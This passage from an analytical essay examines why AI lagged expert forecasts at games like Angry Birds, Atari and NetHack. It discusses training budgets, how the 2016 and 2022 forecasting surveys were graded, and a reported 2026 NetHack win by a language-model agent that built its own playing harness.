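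Something similar happened with Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. In August 2017, Irpan (2017) wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that current methods could solve neither Dota 2 nor StarCraft and that researchers needed new ideas. OpenAI's researchers had also expected to need new ideas. But after their program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI (2019) reported that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

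### What the winning projects used

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that training took 34 hours. In that time, 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, played 21 million practice games, and 64 newer TPUs trained the network. A single chip would have needed about 19 years to play those games. Details of the earlier AlphaGo programs are vaguer. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) mentions thousands of TPUs and months of training.

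AlphaStar consisted of 12 agents that trained by playing one another. Each used 32 TPUs for 44 days and played 16,000 matches at a time. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) estimated the cost from Google's public price of $8 an hour per TPU:

384 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours × $8 = $3,244,032

DeepMind and Google have the same parent company, so DeepMind probably paid less. But the estimate covers only one training run and leaves out salaries and the cost of the ordinary processors that ran the game.

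An earlier version of AlphaStar had trained for 14 days. The technology site bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. Vinyals and Silver, two of the project's leaders, said in answers to readers' questions that this meant about 10 million games, and that some agents had played less.

OpenAI Five had far more practice, about 45,000 years of Dota 2. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimated that the training took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, equivalent to a machine doing a million billion calculations a second for 770 days. The program trained for 180 days over ten months, and up to 1,536 graphics processors updated its network.

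OpenAI didn't have a fast version of Dota 2, so it ran an enormous number of copies. Each ran at about half normal speed, because a machine could then run slightly more than twice as many. OpenAI (2018) reported that an early version of its system used 128,000 processor cores and played 180 years of games a day. One half-speed game per core would give 64,000 days of play each day, or about 175 years, which is close to the reported figure.

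The table compares these projects with attempts at Angry Birds and NetHack. It includes only one estimate of training cost, because the laboratories reported their resources in chips and days rather than money.

| Project | People | Machines | Training time | Practice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go (2017) | 13 authors | 5,064 TPUs | 34 hours | 21 million games | No figure |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 42 authors | 384 TPUs | 44 days | Up to 200 years per agent in the earlier version | $3.2 million at public prices |
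| OpenAI Five (2019) | 25 authors | Up to 1,536 graphics processors for learning | 180 days | 45,000 years | No figure |
| First Angry Birds contest (2012) | 16 contestants | No figure | Five weeks to write the programs | No figure | No figure |
| DQ-Birds, Angry Birds (2018) | 2 authors | No figure | No figure | About 115,000 screenshots | No figure |
| Kakao Brain, NetHack (2021) | 6 authors | 16 graphics processors | 28 hours per network | 10 billion steps per network | $20,000 in prizes for the whole contest |

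The number of authors is a poor measure of labour, since some people work on a project for years and others for weeks. The amount of play used for training differs so much between agents that rough figures are enough to compare it. If each of DQ-Birds' screenshots represents one shot, and a shot takes ten seconds to settle, Nikonova and Gemrot trained their agent on about 13 days of play. OpenAI Five trained on over a million times as much.

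For NetHack, moves are a better measure. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times a second, so its 45,000 years of play comes to about ten trillion moves for each player. That is about a thousand times as many as each of Kakao Brain's networks made, and over 250 times as many as the agents that Matthews and colleagues trained in 2026 made.

### What the Angry Birds teams left undone

The first Angry Birds contest was closer than the later ones. The Leader reports that the human winner, Dengji Zhao, had never played before and scored 565,000 points, only 35,000 more than the best program. A team had reached about 94% of his score after five weeks of work. One entrant, a data miner, spent a month on a simulator that did not match the game. Renz expected programs to improve as such contests became more popular.

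But the Angry Birds contest didn't grow. It had 16 contestants in 2012 and ten agents in 2017, nearly all from universities and research institutes. Stephenson and colleagues list one company among the entrants, the online retailer Zazzle, which worked on the agent Eagle's Wing with the University of Alberta. The organisers increased the memory of each team's computer from 4 to 8 gigabytes, about what an ordinary laptop had, to accommodate one agent that used a neural network.

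Some promising improvements were not made for years. IHSEV, the agent with its own simulator, first entered in 2013. Its makers had proposed correcting the simulator by comparing each shot's predicted and actual results, but they hadn't built this by 2017. IHSEV also chose shots without accounting for which birds were left. No other agent in 2017 successfully tried different tap times, and most used a fixed rule.

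A full-time team could presumably have fixed much of this in a few months. The unfixed problems are better evidence of neglect than the absence of a famous laboratory, because they point to specific work that nobody had done. But that work might not have been enough to beat people, especially on the harder levels of 2017.

### Why laboratories chose other games

A game's popularity can affect whether a laboratory works on it. According to the publisher Holloway, OpenAI's staff chose Dota 2 after looking on Twitch, where people watch others play, for the most popular games that ran on Linux and that a program could connect to. Dota 2's 2019 world championship had more than $35 million in prize money, so a victory over the champions was certain to attract attention. A program that beat 45 conference visitors at Angry Birds would have attracted much less.

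Dota 2 also had an interface that gave the program the position and health of every visible unit as numbers. OpenAI estimated that working from the picture instead would have required thousands of graphics processors just to draw the game. For StarCraft, the game's maker, Blizzard, supplied DeepMind with recorded human games. Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 of them and found human data critical to AlphaStar's success. Angry Birds teams had to work from screenshots of a game whose code was secret.

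Two-player games have another advantage: an agent can practise against itself. Its opponent is then always about as good as it is, so it wins roughly half its games and gets a useful signal at every level of skill. An agent starting out at Montezuma's Revenge has no equally weak opponent to beat. OpenAI tested self-play on a one-against-one version of Dota 2, with rewards based only on whether the agent won or lost. The agent learned about ten times more slowly than with extra rewards, but still reached semi-professional level.

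Low effort can both cause slow progress and result from a game's difficulty. A game without a fast simulator or a convenient interface costs more to work on, because a laboratory has to build these first or pay to run huge numbers of slow copies of the game. If laboratories avoid the game for that reason, it is both neglected and hard, and no one can tell from the contest results which of the two explains the slow progress.

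By 2021, the lack of a simulator was no longer a good reason for a rich laboratory to avoid Angry Birds. The clone that Xue and colleagues used for their Phy-Q test runs up to 50 times faster than normal. A thousand processors, each running one copy at that speed, would produce about 137 years of play a day, more than half of OpenAI Five's average of 250.

Practice on an imitation may not carry over to the real game. MYTBirds trained on an imitation and did badly in the contest. One possible remedy is to vary the game randomly during practice, as OpenAI did with units' health and speed so that its agent couldn't rely on exact values. OpenAI's robotics team used a similar method to transfer skills from a simulation to real robots. Nobody seems to have tried this on Angry Birds with anything like OpenAI's resources.

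### The laboratories that did try

This explanation fits Montezuma's Revenge least well, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Uber all worked on the game between 2016 and 2020. Extra practice alone did little. A new method mattered more than a large budget, since Go-Explore could finish the first level on a single machine.

The effort explanation is worth testing only if it claims that existing methods would have worked if someone had applied them seriously, which was true of Dota 2 but not of Montezuma's Revenge. A defender could reply that inventing methods is also effort, and that agents overtook the average person at Montezuma's Revenge within about two years of DeepMind's count-based bonus. But if any useful idea counts as effort, the explanation can account for every delay, because more thought might always have produced the idea sooner.

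NetHack falls somewhere between the other two games in the effort it received. Facebook's AI group, later Meta AI, built the research version of the game and sponsored the 2021 contest with DeepMind, but maintaining a test for other researchers differs from trying to win it. Hambro and colleagues wanted independent researchers and academic laboratories to take part, and one of the sample agents trained in under a day on a single consumer graphics card. Kakao Brain's six networks needed about 2,700 processor-hours in total, while AlphaStar used about 405,000, or 150 times as many.

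A much larger attempt was feasible. Facebook AI wrote that two graphics processors could train an agent on 1.2 billion steps of NetHack a day. At that rate, 2,000 processors would match OpenAI Five's ten trillion moves in about nine days, though a larger network would take longer.

It is less clear whether more effort would have worked. Piterbarg and colleagues concluded from short training runs that "mere scaling is insufficient" to match the best symbolic bots, and the fitted curves of Tuyls and colleagues suggest the same. But both studies relied on copying a bot, and a program that learned mainly from its own games might have a different limit.

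OpenAI's experience with Dota 2 suggests that limits found in small experiments may not hold in larger ones. Researchers had generally believed that long games would need new methods, but OpenAI Five succeeded without them. Its designers gradually raised γ, the weight on later rewards, to 0.9997 during training, while the NetHack agent of Matthews and colleagues collapsed at values above 0.9995. More computation might have helped that agent look further ahead too. But a game of Dota 2 takes about 20,000 moves, while Hambro and colleagues say a winning game of NetHack takes hundreds of thousands. OpenAI also simplified its task by allowing only 17 of the game's 117 characters and by writing rules for which items to buy.

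### What the explanation predicts

If neglect was the main reason for a delay, AI should succeed at the game soon after a well-funded team applies existing methods to it. StarCraft II and Dota 2 fit this prediction, as AI succeeded at each within about three years of a leading laboratory taking it up. Several years of serious but unsuccessful work on a game would count against this explanation.

These successes probably make the prediction look better than it is. Laboratories prefer games they think they can win, and they have little reason to announce a failure. If one had spent six months on Angry Birds and given up, outsiders would probably not know. The NetHack win reported in September 2026 is a partial test of the prediction. A more direct test would be a public attempt at Angry Birds by a leading laboratory that stated its methods and budget in advance.

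## The explanation that the forecasts or their grading were at fault

AI progress on a game can also look late because the forecast was poor, or because the grader used a different test from the survey's. Patrick Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, and Scott Alexander both graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023. Both thought the panel had done well overall but found games among the disappointments. They treated the Angry Birds forecast differently, and both may have misgraded the forecast for the main Atari task.

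### Levermore's score

Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023 and estimated that the panel had expected about nine. He admitted that some of his judgments were debatable and gave a 90% chance that the true number was between 7 and 15.

He measured the panel's accuracy with a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

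Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't happen and 0.01 if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The respondents whose answers Levermore used had given a year for each of three probabilities, so he had to convert these into one probability per task. He allowed laboratories the extra year in the definition of "feasible", so he graded the probabilities forecast for five and a half years after the survey. He rounded down to the highest probability whose date had passed by then, so a task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten years counted as a 10% forecast.

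The panel benefited from this rule on Angry Birds. The panel's 90% date was six years after the survey, half a year beyond the cut-off, so Levermore's method treats it as a 50% forecast. The table shows his rule applied to the game-playing tasks.

| Task | Forecast after rounding | Levermore's verdict | Cost | Cost with the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 50% | Unmet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
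| StarCraft II | 50% | Unmet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 50% | Unmet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All Atari games | 10% | Unmet | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Random new game | 10% | Unmet | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Go, with no more practice than a person | 10% | Unmet | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| World Series of Poker | 90% | Met | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Levermore first published a score of 0.19. He writes that he raised it to 0.21 after reversing two verdicts. He had counted the StarCraft task as met and the task of explaining a program's moves in a game as unmet. The StarCraft change had no effect, because a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the task is met. The other change accounts for the whole difference, since it raised that task's score from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks.

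So the score is quite sensitive to single verdicts. When a reader suggested that ChatGPT could already write a good school essay, Levermore calculated that accepting this would also have raised the original score from 0.19 to 0.21.

A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Levermore also tried making every forecast 1.5 times later, which gave 0.26, and 1.5 times sooner, which gave 0.29. He took this as a sign that the panel's dates were about right on average. However, the rounding rule he describes seems to produce smaller differences, with scores of about 0.24 and 0.25.

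It is harder to tell whether the panel knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got a score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is better, at about 0.27, but still worse than the panel's score. But a forecaster who expected nine successes with no idea which tasks they would be, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22.

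Levermore thought that progress had been faster than expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. The individual verdicts support this. Of the seven tasks that counted as 50% forecasts, AI had achieved three, none of which was a game. The four failures were Angry Birds, StarCraft, the 20-minute Atari task and folding laundry. The evidence for a lag in games therefore comes from only three tasks, and the wording of two of them is debatable.

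### The second panel's answers

Alexander compared dates instead of calculating a score. By his count, the 2016 panel predicted six tasks too early and six too late, so it had no overall bias. Counting every delay in his table, however short, raises the number predicted too early to eight, which changes the result little. He allowed no extra year for feasibility, so he counted Angry Birds as a miss at 90% before Levermore's method did. The difference disappeared by the middle of 2023, when the extra year ran out.

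Alexander was ready to admire the 2016 panel until he looked at the 2022 answers. By his grading, nine tasks were achieved earlier than the 2022 panel expected and none later. ChatGPT achieved five of the nine about three months after the survey closed, although the respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. They also expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Pluribus had already beaten professionals in 2019.

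The order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to master the tasks had almost no relation to the order in which it did. Alexander puts the correlation at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Angry Birds was again the task expected soonest.

Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's Law, a joke named after the writer Charles Platt, who noticed that people always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Alexander suggests that respondents also choose a number of years that sounds right for smaller tasks, roughly three for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. If so, the Angry Birds date mostly reflects how easy the game sounds. A researcher who had never tried to write a program for it would picture a children's phone game with one simple control and predict an early date.

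To test this, Alexander measured how far each task's predicted date moved between the two surveys. The date would have moved by zero years if respondents had kept predicting the same calendar year, and by six if they had kept predicting the same number of years ahead. The median task's date moved by three years and that of Angry Birds by four.

However, a predicted date can move even when the forecaster isn't guessing. If a task has the same 16% chance of being solved every year, the median wait is always about four years, so a sensible forecaster would predict the same wait in 2022 as in 2016. The Angry Birds date also had to move by at least two years because 2020 had already passed.

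The fall in the expected wait for Angry Birds from four years to two seems harder to defend. Six years without a victory, including the poor results of 2017, should have made a well-informed respondent more cautious about this game. General progress in AI could justify some optimism, but the poker answers suggest that many respondents hadn't followed what programs could do at particular games.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

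People without a settled opinion tend to make one up when asked, and small changes in wording can then have large effects. Alexander cites a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals".

The 2016 survey contains a much larger effect of this kind. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. They asked others about every occupation instead, and the figure was 122 years. The two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

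Whether a question fixes the probability or the number of years also affects the answers. Respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median of ten years, while others asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore compared the two versions for ten tasks and found that fixing the number of years implied a later date for five, the same date for three and an earlier date for two.

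Grace and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for the question about machines doing every task. People who saw the fixed-probabilities version gave waits about 29% shorter (a coefficient of −0.34 in a regression on the logarithm of the waiting time, where e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71), though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

Both graders used the fixed-probabilities answers. If the same factor applied to Angry Birds, correcting for it would lengthen the six-year wait for a 90% chance to about eight and a half years, or late 2024. No program is publicly known to have beaten the best human players by then either, so an effect of this size could explain two or three years of the delay, but not all of it.

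### Whether Agent57 met the Atari forecast

The most important grading dispute is about the task of beating professional testers on all Atari games. Alexander and Levermore both count it as unmet. But Katja Grace, who led the survey, thought the task was more likely than not already feasible when she wrote *Atari early*, the day after DeepMind announced Agent57 in 2020.

If she is right, this task wasn't late at all, and arrived before even the panel's 10% date of 2021.

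Part of the disagreement comes from a paraphrase. Alexander's table describes the task as beating "the best human Atari players", while the survey's wording was "professional game testers". Agent57 fails Alexander's harder version because its score on Montezuma's Revenge is less than a hundredth of the human record, though about twice the usual human benchmark.

The benchmark comes largely from DeepMind's 2015 paper on the deep Q-network. Grace quoted its description of a professional tester who practiced each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each. The tester had no sound and couldn't pause or reload. Grace doubted that such testers were top players, partly because she easily found higher scores online. The time limit also lowers the human score in any game where a good player can survive longer than five minutes.

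To compare games with different scoring, researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (tester's score − random player's score)

A result above 100% means that the agent beat the benchmark, which is harder in some games than in others. Skiing scores are negative because they measure lost time. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list −17,098 for random play, −4,337 for the human benchmark and −3,272 for perfect play, so a perfect player would score only 108%. On Montezuma's Revenge, the human expert's score is more than 700%.

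The survey's organisers very probably had in mind the professional tester from the 2015 paper, even if two hours of practice did not make that tester a strong opponent. The survey question cites that paper, and its phrase about professional testers matches the paper's. The charts in DeepMind's announcement, by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, label the same benchmark "Average Human", which sounds weaker, so a reader who relied on the label could reasonably conclude that Agent57 had not met the forecast.

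The word "all" is a bigger problem, because Agent57 played only 57 of the hundreds of Atari 2600 games. Grace points out that researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of 123 suitable games, so success on them should be some evidence about the rest. But it can't rule out a few exceptions. If three of the 123 games were too hard for Agent57, a random choice of 50 would miss all three about one time in five. Researchers had also spent eight years developing methods on these particular games. Grace considered this and thought a good laboratory could handle any remaining games within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires.

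Roughly three of the 57 wins were also narrow, with reported scores no more than 17% above the benchmark. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged six training runs for each game and reported the highest point the average reached during training, which overstates the performance of an agent whose results fluctuate. A single loss would be enough to fail a test that requires wins on all the games. Grace also found it less clear who had set the benchmark for the eight games that were not in the 2015 paper.

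Other complaints about Agent57 are less relevant to the forecast. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to pass the benchmark on Skiing, but the survey set no limit on practice for this task. The survey also did not require the sticky actions that Ecoffet and colleagues wanted.

On balance, Grace's verdict fits the wording better than Alexander's and Levermore's. The remaining doubts are about a few narrow wins and some untested games, and the extra year in the definition probably covers both. Changing this verdict would raise Levermore's Brier score for the panel from 0.21 to 0.24, making the panel look less accurate because it was too pessimistic about a game task.

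### StarCraft, quick learning and poker

For StarCraft, a strict reading has the opposite effect. AlphaStar did not play from a video of the screen, which the wording in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* requires. It ranked above almost all players but did not show that it could beat the very best players half of the time. Grace wrote in 2020 that programs seemed close but had not met the forecast as *Atari early* stated it.

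The case for counting StarCraft as met depends on feasibility. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could issue commands to keep the games fair, but the survey required no such limit. A faster version with an added vision system might plausibly have qualified within a year, though nobody demonstrated one. The task missed its median date of 2021 on the strict reading. Its 90% date passed in mid-2026, and the extra year runs until mid-2027.

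The 20-minute Atari task is harder to grade because the survey's organisers left out some of the conditions. An agent has to beat human novices on half of the games, but the usual benchmark comes from professionals with two hours of practice, so a program could score below it and still beat a novice. The organisers also didn't say whether the agent could train on other Atari games first, though they explicitly allowed this for the random new game. The task's median date was 2021, and Alexander and Levermore both count it as unmet. This may well be a real lag, but a grader would first need to settle the missing conditions.

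Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, graded his own forecasts for 2017 and found that he had forgotten to specify some of the rules for judging the ones about Atari.

Stricter grading can also turn a success into a miss. In comments on *Atari early*, several readers discussed whether poker programs were good enough to win the World Series of Poker. One pointed out that the tournament seats nine or ten people at a table and that a winner must play in person. Another said that the programs didn't adapt to exploit weak opponents, as a human professional would. The judges Alexander mentions all accepted Pluribus as a success. If they had not, poker would have been a second miss at 90%, after Angry Birds, and the supposed lag in games would have looked worse.

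### How much one miss can show

Under strict grading, only Angry Birds clearly failed at the 90% level. StarCraft missed its median date, the 20-minute Atari task probably did too, and the forecast that covers Montezuma's Revenge came true early.

Three forecasts had reached their 90% dates by the end of 2022, and at least one miss among them was fairly likely. If each had exactly a 90% chance of being correct and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

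By mid-2026, nine tasks had passed their 90% dates, so a well-calibrated panel should expect about one miss. If StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari task are still unmet when their extra year ends in 2027, the panel will have missed at least three of the nine. That should happen only about 5% of the time if the misses are independent. They probably aren't, because games may share the same obstacles, so the true figure is probably higher. It would still be fair to suspect that the panel had underestimated the difficulty of games.

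People discuss Angry Birds because it is the worst miss among 32 tasks, and the worst miss in any large set is likely to be due partly to an unusually bad forecast as well as to slow progress. The few people who supplied the date may never have thought much about the game. An explanation of the delay therefore doesn't have to account for every year since 2020.

But a bad forecast can only explain why the result was surprising. People would have beaten the programs in 2017 whatever the panel had predicted, and the reasons must lie in the game, the methods or the effort put into them.

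## How NetHack was won in 2026, and what the win shows

A language-model agent won NetHack on 21 September 2026, on a public server where each adventurer has one life. Bots had won older versions of the game, but people had written the rules those bots followed. This agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, and Astra wrote its own code for playing the game.

The win tests the explanation that neural agents lost in 2021 because they lacked knowledge that a programmer could write down. Astra's training data probably included a lot about NetHack, and Astra could also consult the game's source code. The win may show that written knowledge was what the earlier agents lacked, or that a general learned system can now supply such knowledge without a human programmer.

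### How researchers measured progress before the win

Researchers had mostly compared language models at NetHack on BALROG, a benchmark of six kinds of game. BALROG measures progression rather than NetHack's own points, on a scale from 0% at the start of the game to 100% for ascension. The values in between depend on how human players fared after getting equally far.

According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the benchmark's makers took a collection of human games and noted the dungeon levels and experience levels that each player reached, and whether the player won. From these they estimated two probabilities. P₁(d) is the chance that a person who has reached dungeon level d goes on to win, and P₂(x) is the same chance for a person who has reached experience level x. An agent that gets as far as d and x receives the higher of the two:

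progression = max[P₁(d), P₂(x)]

Suppose 8% of the people who reached dungeon level 12 won, and 5% of those who reached experience level 9 did. An agent that reached both would score 8%, even if it died a moment later. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, the benchmark averages a model's score over 5 to 25 games with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a game's random events.

The score can overstate how well an agent is playing. A person who reaches level 12 has usually become strong enough to survive there, but an agent that rushes down the stairs may arrive with little more than its starting equipment. It gets the same score with almost no chance of winning. The scale also makes early progress look small, because most people who get through the first few levels still lose.

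### What language models could do with tools and memory

Language models started close to zero on this scale. In one experiment in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, 14 models chose single commands, such as one step or one kick, and averaged 0.69%. Their average deepest level was 1.19, which means they rarely got past the first level. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14, reached level 4 in only 3% of its games.

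The researchers then let the same models choose from 78 skills, Python programs for common tasks such as exploring a level, fighting hand to hand, leaving a shop or escaping in an emergency. Average progression rose to 1.98% and the average deepest level to 2.88. GPT-5 now reached level 4 in 84% of its games. The cost per game fell from $4.35 to about $0.59, because one decision could cover many moves. Agents with and without the skills had the same automatic records of the map and their possessions, so the gain must come from the skills.

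The skills also helped small models learn. Over the same number of training updates, two models gained on average 7.2 times as much depth when they practised with the skills as when they practised with single commands. This supports the view that written routines were part of what neural agents lacked. But even GPT-5 with all 78 skills came nowhere near winning.

Memory seems to have been another weakness. BALROG's standard agent receives only the last 16 observations and has no tools, so it has no record of an altar or shop it saw earlier unless it has mentioned it recently. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with software of the same name that adds every observation, action and result to a text file. The language model can search this file for a word or write a short program to analyse it, so nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter.

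PRO-LONG's best single game of NetHack scored 25.7%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published game. In another experiment, an agent played five games in a row on one fixed seed and kept its log from game to game. The best score in such a series was 40.8%. Agents with the log scored up to 2.2 times as much as the same kind of agent without it, even though the agents without it could still write notes.

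The higher figure needs some caution, partly because five games give an agent five chances of a lucky one. If a player passes some mark in 10% of games, the best of five independent games passes it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The fixed seed also helps, because the shuffled appearances of potions and scrolls should be the same each time, while an ordinary player has to identify everything again in each new game.

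Still, the comparison with agents that had no log is fair, since they also played five games on a fixed seed. The log's only information about NetHack comes from the agent's own experience, so a lack of general facts about the game does not easily explain the result. The result fits Tuyls and colleagues' finding that networks trained to copy the bot AutoAscend predicted its moves better when they could see more of the current game.

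None of these agents had a realistic chance of winning, because Fox and colleagues stopped each game after 20,000 actions and most winning games take longer.

### The win on 21 September

The person behind the win is a blogger called Kenny, who had played NetHack for years without winning. In a January 2026 post on *Vaguely Aligned*, Kenny first described an attempt to get language models to play the game. The attempt used a harness called Glyphbox, which gave the model ready-made commands for pathfinding and exploration, hid old observations to save space and had the model keep notes. None of the models Kenny tried with it won.

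At that time, Kenny believed that a model would win only with a carefully handmade harness. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra instead built the harness itself, and that Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. Astra came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third.

Astra's harness gave it the text of the terminal screen with some added structure. Astra could send several actions at once, with safeguards against blindly repeating a key as the situation changed. Helper programs handled the tedious parts of play, and Astra stored its memory in files rather than in one very long conversation. AutoAscend's programmers had built much the same aids by hand in 2021.

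The winning character, a dwarvish Valkyrie named CodexDelver, ascended after 37,140 turns of NetHack 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public server. The number in the server log's file name corresponds to 9 September, probably the day the game began, so the game may have taken about twelve days.

The Valkyrie is one of the strongest roles, and many players recommend a dwarvish one to beginners. A dwarvish Valkyrie can see warm-blooded monsters in the dark, and most inhabitants of the Gnomish Mines leave her alone. A program that could win only as a Valkyrie would have gained little in the 2021 contest.

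Astra also had access to NetHack's source code while playing. The code specifies how much damage each weapon does, which monsters are dangerous to touch and how prayer works. It doesn't show where the stairs are in a particular dungeon, so Astra still had to explore and to identify objects. Many human experts study the source too, and players don't usually consider this cheating, but it makes the win weaker evidence of what Astra could have worked out or remembered alone.

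Kenny claims only that this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. BotHack and SWAGGINZZZ had already won earlier versions of the game. *SWAGGINZZZ*, the makers' account of that bot, puts its win at 2,087 turns, and Astra's game was nearly 18 times as long.

### How rarely a winner can make a fatal mistake

The length of the game gives a rough idea of how reliable Astra had to be. If the risk of death on each turn is p, the chance of surviving 37,140 turns is (1 − p)³⁷¹⁴⁰. For an even chance of survival,

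(1 − p)³⁷¹⁴⁰ = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/37,140) ≈ 0.000019.

That is about 1.9 deaths per 100,000 turns. A player with a one in 10,000 risk of dying each turn would survive a game of this length only about 2.4% of the time. To survive nine games out of ten, the player would have to keep the risk below three in a million per turn.

A shorter game leaves less time for mistakes. SWAGGINZZZ could have had about a 33 in 100,000 risk of dying on each turn and still had an even chance of surviving all 2,087 turns.

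In practice, the danger is very uneven. Walking across an explored level is almost harmless, but some monsters can kill a healthy adventurer within a few turns. If a game contained 50 serious dangers and nothing else could kill the player, the player would need about a 98.6% chance of surviving each one to have an even chance of winning. This figure is a better guide to what the player has to do well, though nobody knows how many such dangers Astra faced.

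AutoAscend shows why a low average risk isn't enough. Its median game lasts about 27,500 key presses, which implies a risk of dying of roughly 2.5 in 100,000 per key press. Key presses and turns differ, but the two risks are of similar size. But AutoAscend spends those key presses near the top of the dungeon, while a winner has to keep the risk this low while fetching the Amulet from the bottom and crossing the final levels.

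The arithmetic may also explain why a language model benefits from helper programs. A model that thinks afresh about every move has tens of thousands of chances to overlook its character's health or hit the wrong monster. Code can reliably check for these things on every turn, and the model can take over in situations that the programmer didn't expect, where the code is weak.

Other long games are more forgiving than NetHack. Four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft in October 2026 despite 605 deaths (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*).

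### How much one win can show

The evidence that Astra's character won is good. The game took place on a server that Kenny doesn't run, and the server logged the result itself. Kenny has also published records of all three attempts. The server's log doesn't show who chose the moves, so readers depend mainly on Kenny's account and records for evidence that no person helped. No other team is publicly known to have repeated the win with Astra.

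Astra's win rate is much less certain. Suppose Kenny had planned to continue until the first win. A player who wins 1% of games would succeed within three attempts about 3% of the time, while one who wins 80% would need at least three attempts about 4% of the time (0.2²). A first win on the third attempt would be surprising but not impossible at either of these rates, and is easy to reconcile with any rate between them.

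Kenny's remark that the first attempt came close makes a very low win rate somewhat less likely. But people write about a first win more often than about another defeat, and if many others were trying NetHack with language models that month, one of them might have won by luck.

*Beating the frontier on NetHack*, by Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) of the testing company Antithesis, is harsher, calling previous wins by bots and AI "skin-of-their-teeth affairs involving lucky seeds" and easy roles. They are describing their own product, so they have a reason to make other wins look unimpressive. But they are right that the role was easy, and one win isn't enough to rule out a lucky dungeon.

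### Antithesis and the difference between searching and playing

Antithesis sells fuzzing, which tests software by running it with huge numbers of different inputs to find those that make it fail. Wilson, its chief executive, traces the company to a lunch where a colleague proposed a fuzzer good enough to beat NetHack. Ryan started working on the game at Antithesis in 2020. In November 2026, the company announced that it could find a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. On the seeds where it succeeded, the median time was less than two minutes.

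A person or a coding agent writes a partial description of a strategy, and Antithesis's software searches for actions that make it work, so no single agent played these games as Astra did. Ryan and colleagues say that capable AI agents using the tool can beat NetHack in as little as 30 seconds.

The figure of 80% is therefore a success rate for finding a way through a given dungeon, which is much easier than winning there in one life. A player who wins one game in 10,000 would almost always lose. But given 16,000 independent tries at each seed, the same player would find at least one win on about 80% of seeds:

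1 − 0.9999¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

These are not Antithesis's numbers, but they show how a search can look reliable even when each try is a long shot.

Restoring saved states makes a search even more powerful. In a game with ten stages and a 10% chance of surviving each, a player who always starts from the beginning would win about once in ten billion tries (0.1¹⁰). A program that saves the game after each stage would need about ten tries per stage, or 100 in total.

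Antithesis's platform suits this kind of search because it runs software on a deterministic virtual computer. A program can return to a promising moment, by restoring it or replaying the inputs, and try something different, as Go-Explore did. Wilson calls repeatability the minimum needed to beat NetHack.

A player on Hardfought can't do any of this. When Astra's first two characters died, it could keep its code and whatever it had learned about playing, but the next game had a new dungeon. Antithesis's result is better evidence that most NetHack seeds can be won and that software can find a winning path quickly. Of the two, only Astra's win shows a program surviving the dangers as it met them.

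### Coding agents that write bots for unfamiliar games

Because NetHack is so well documented, it is hard to tell how much of Astra's success came from knowledge of this particular game. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, report a better test of that question. Their procedure, Gauntlet, asks a coding agent to write a program that plays a game without any further help from a language model:

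1. The agent receives a description of the game, a raw interface for playing it and an empty file for its program. It gets no sample code and no time limit.
2. It writes a program, plays test games, studies what went wrong and revises the code. It decides for itself when to stop.
3. The researchers run the finished program on maps or random seeds that the agent hasn't seen. The language model takes no part in these games.

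In the terms of the 2021 contest, the finished programs are symbolic bots. A neural network wrote them, in place of a human programmer.

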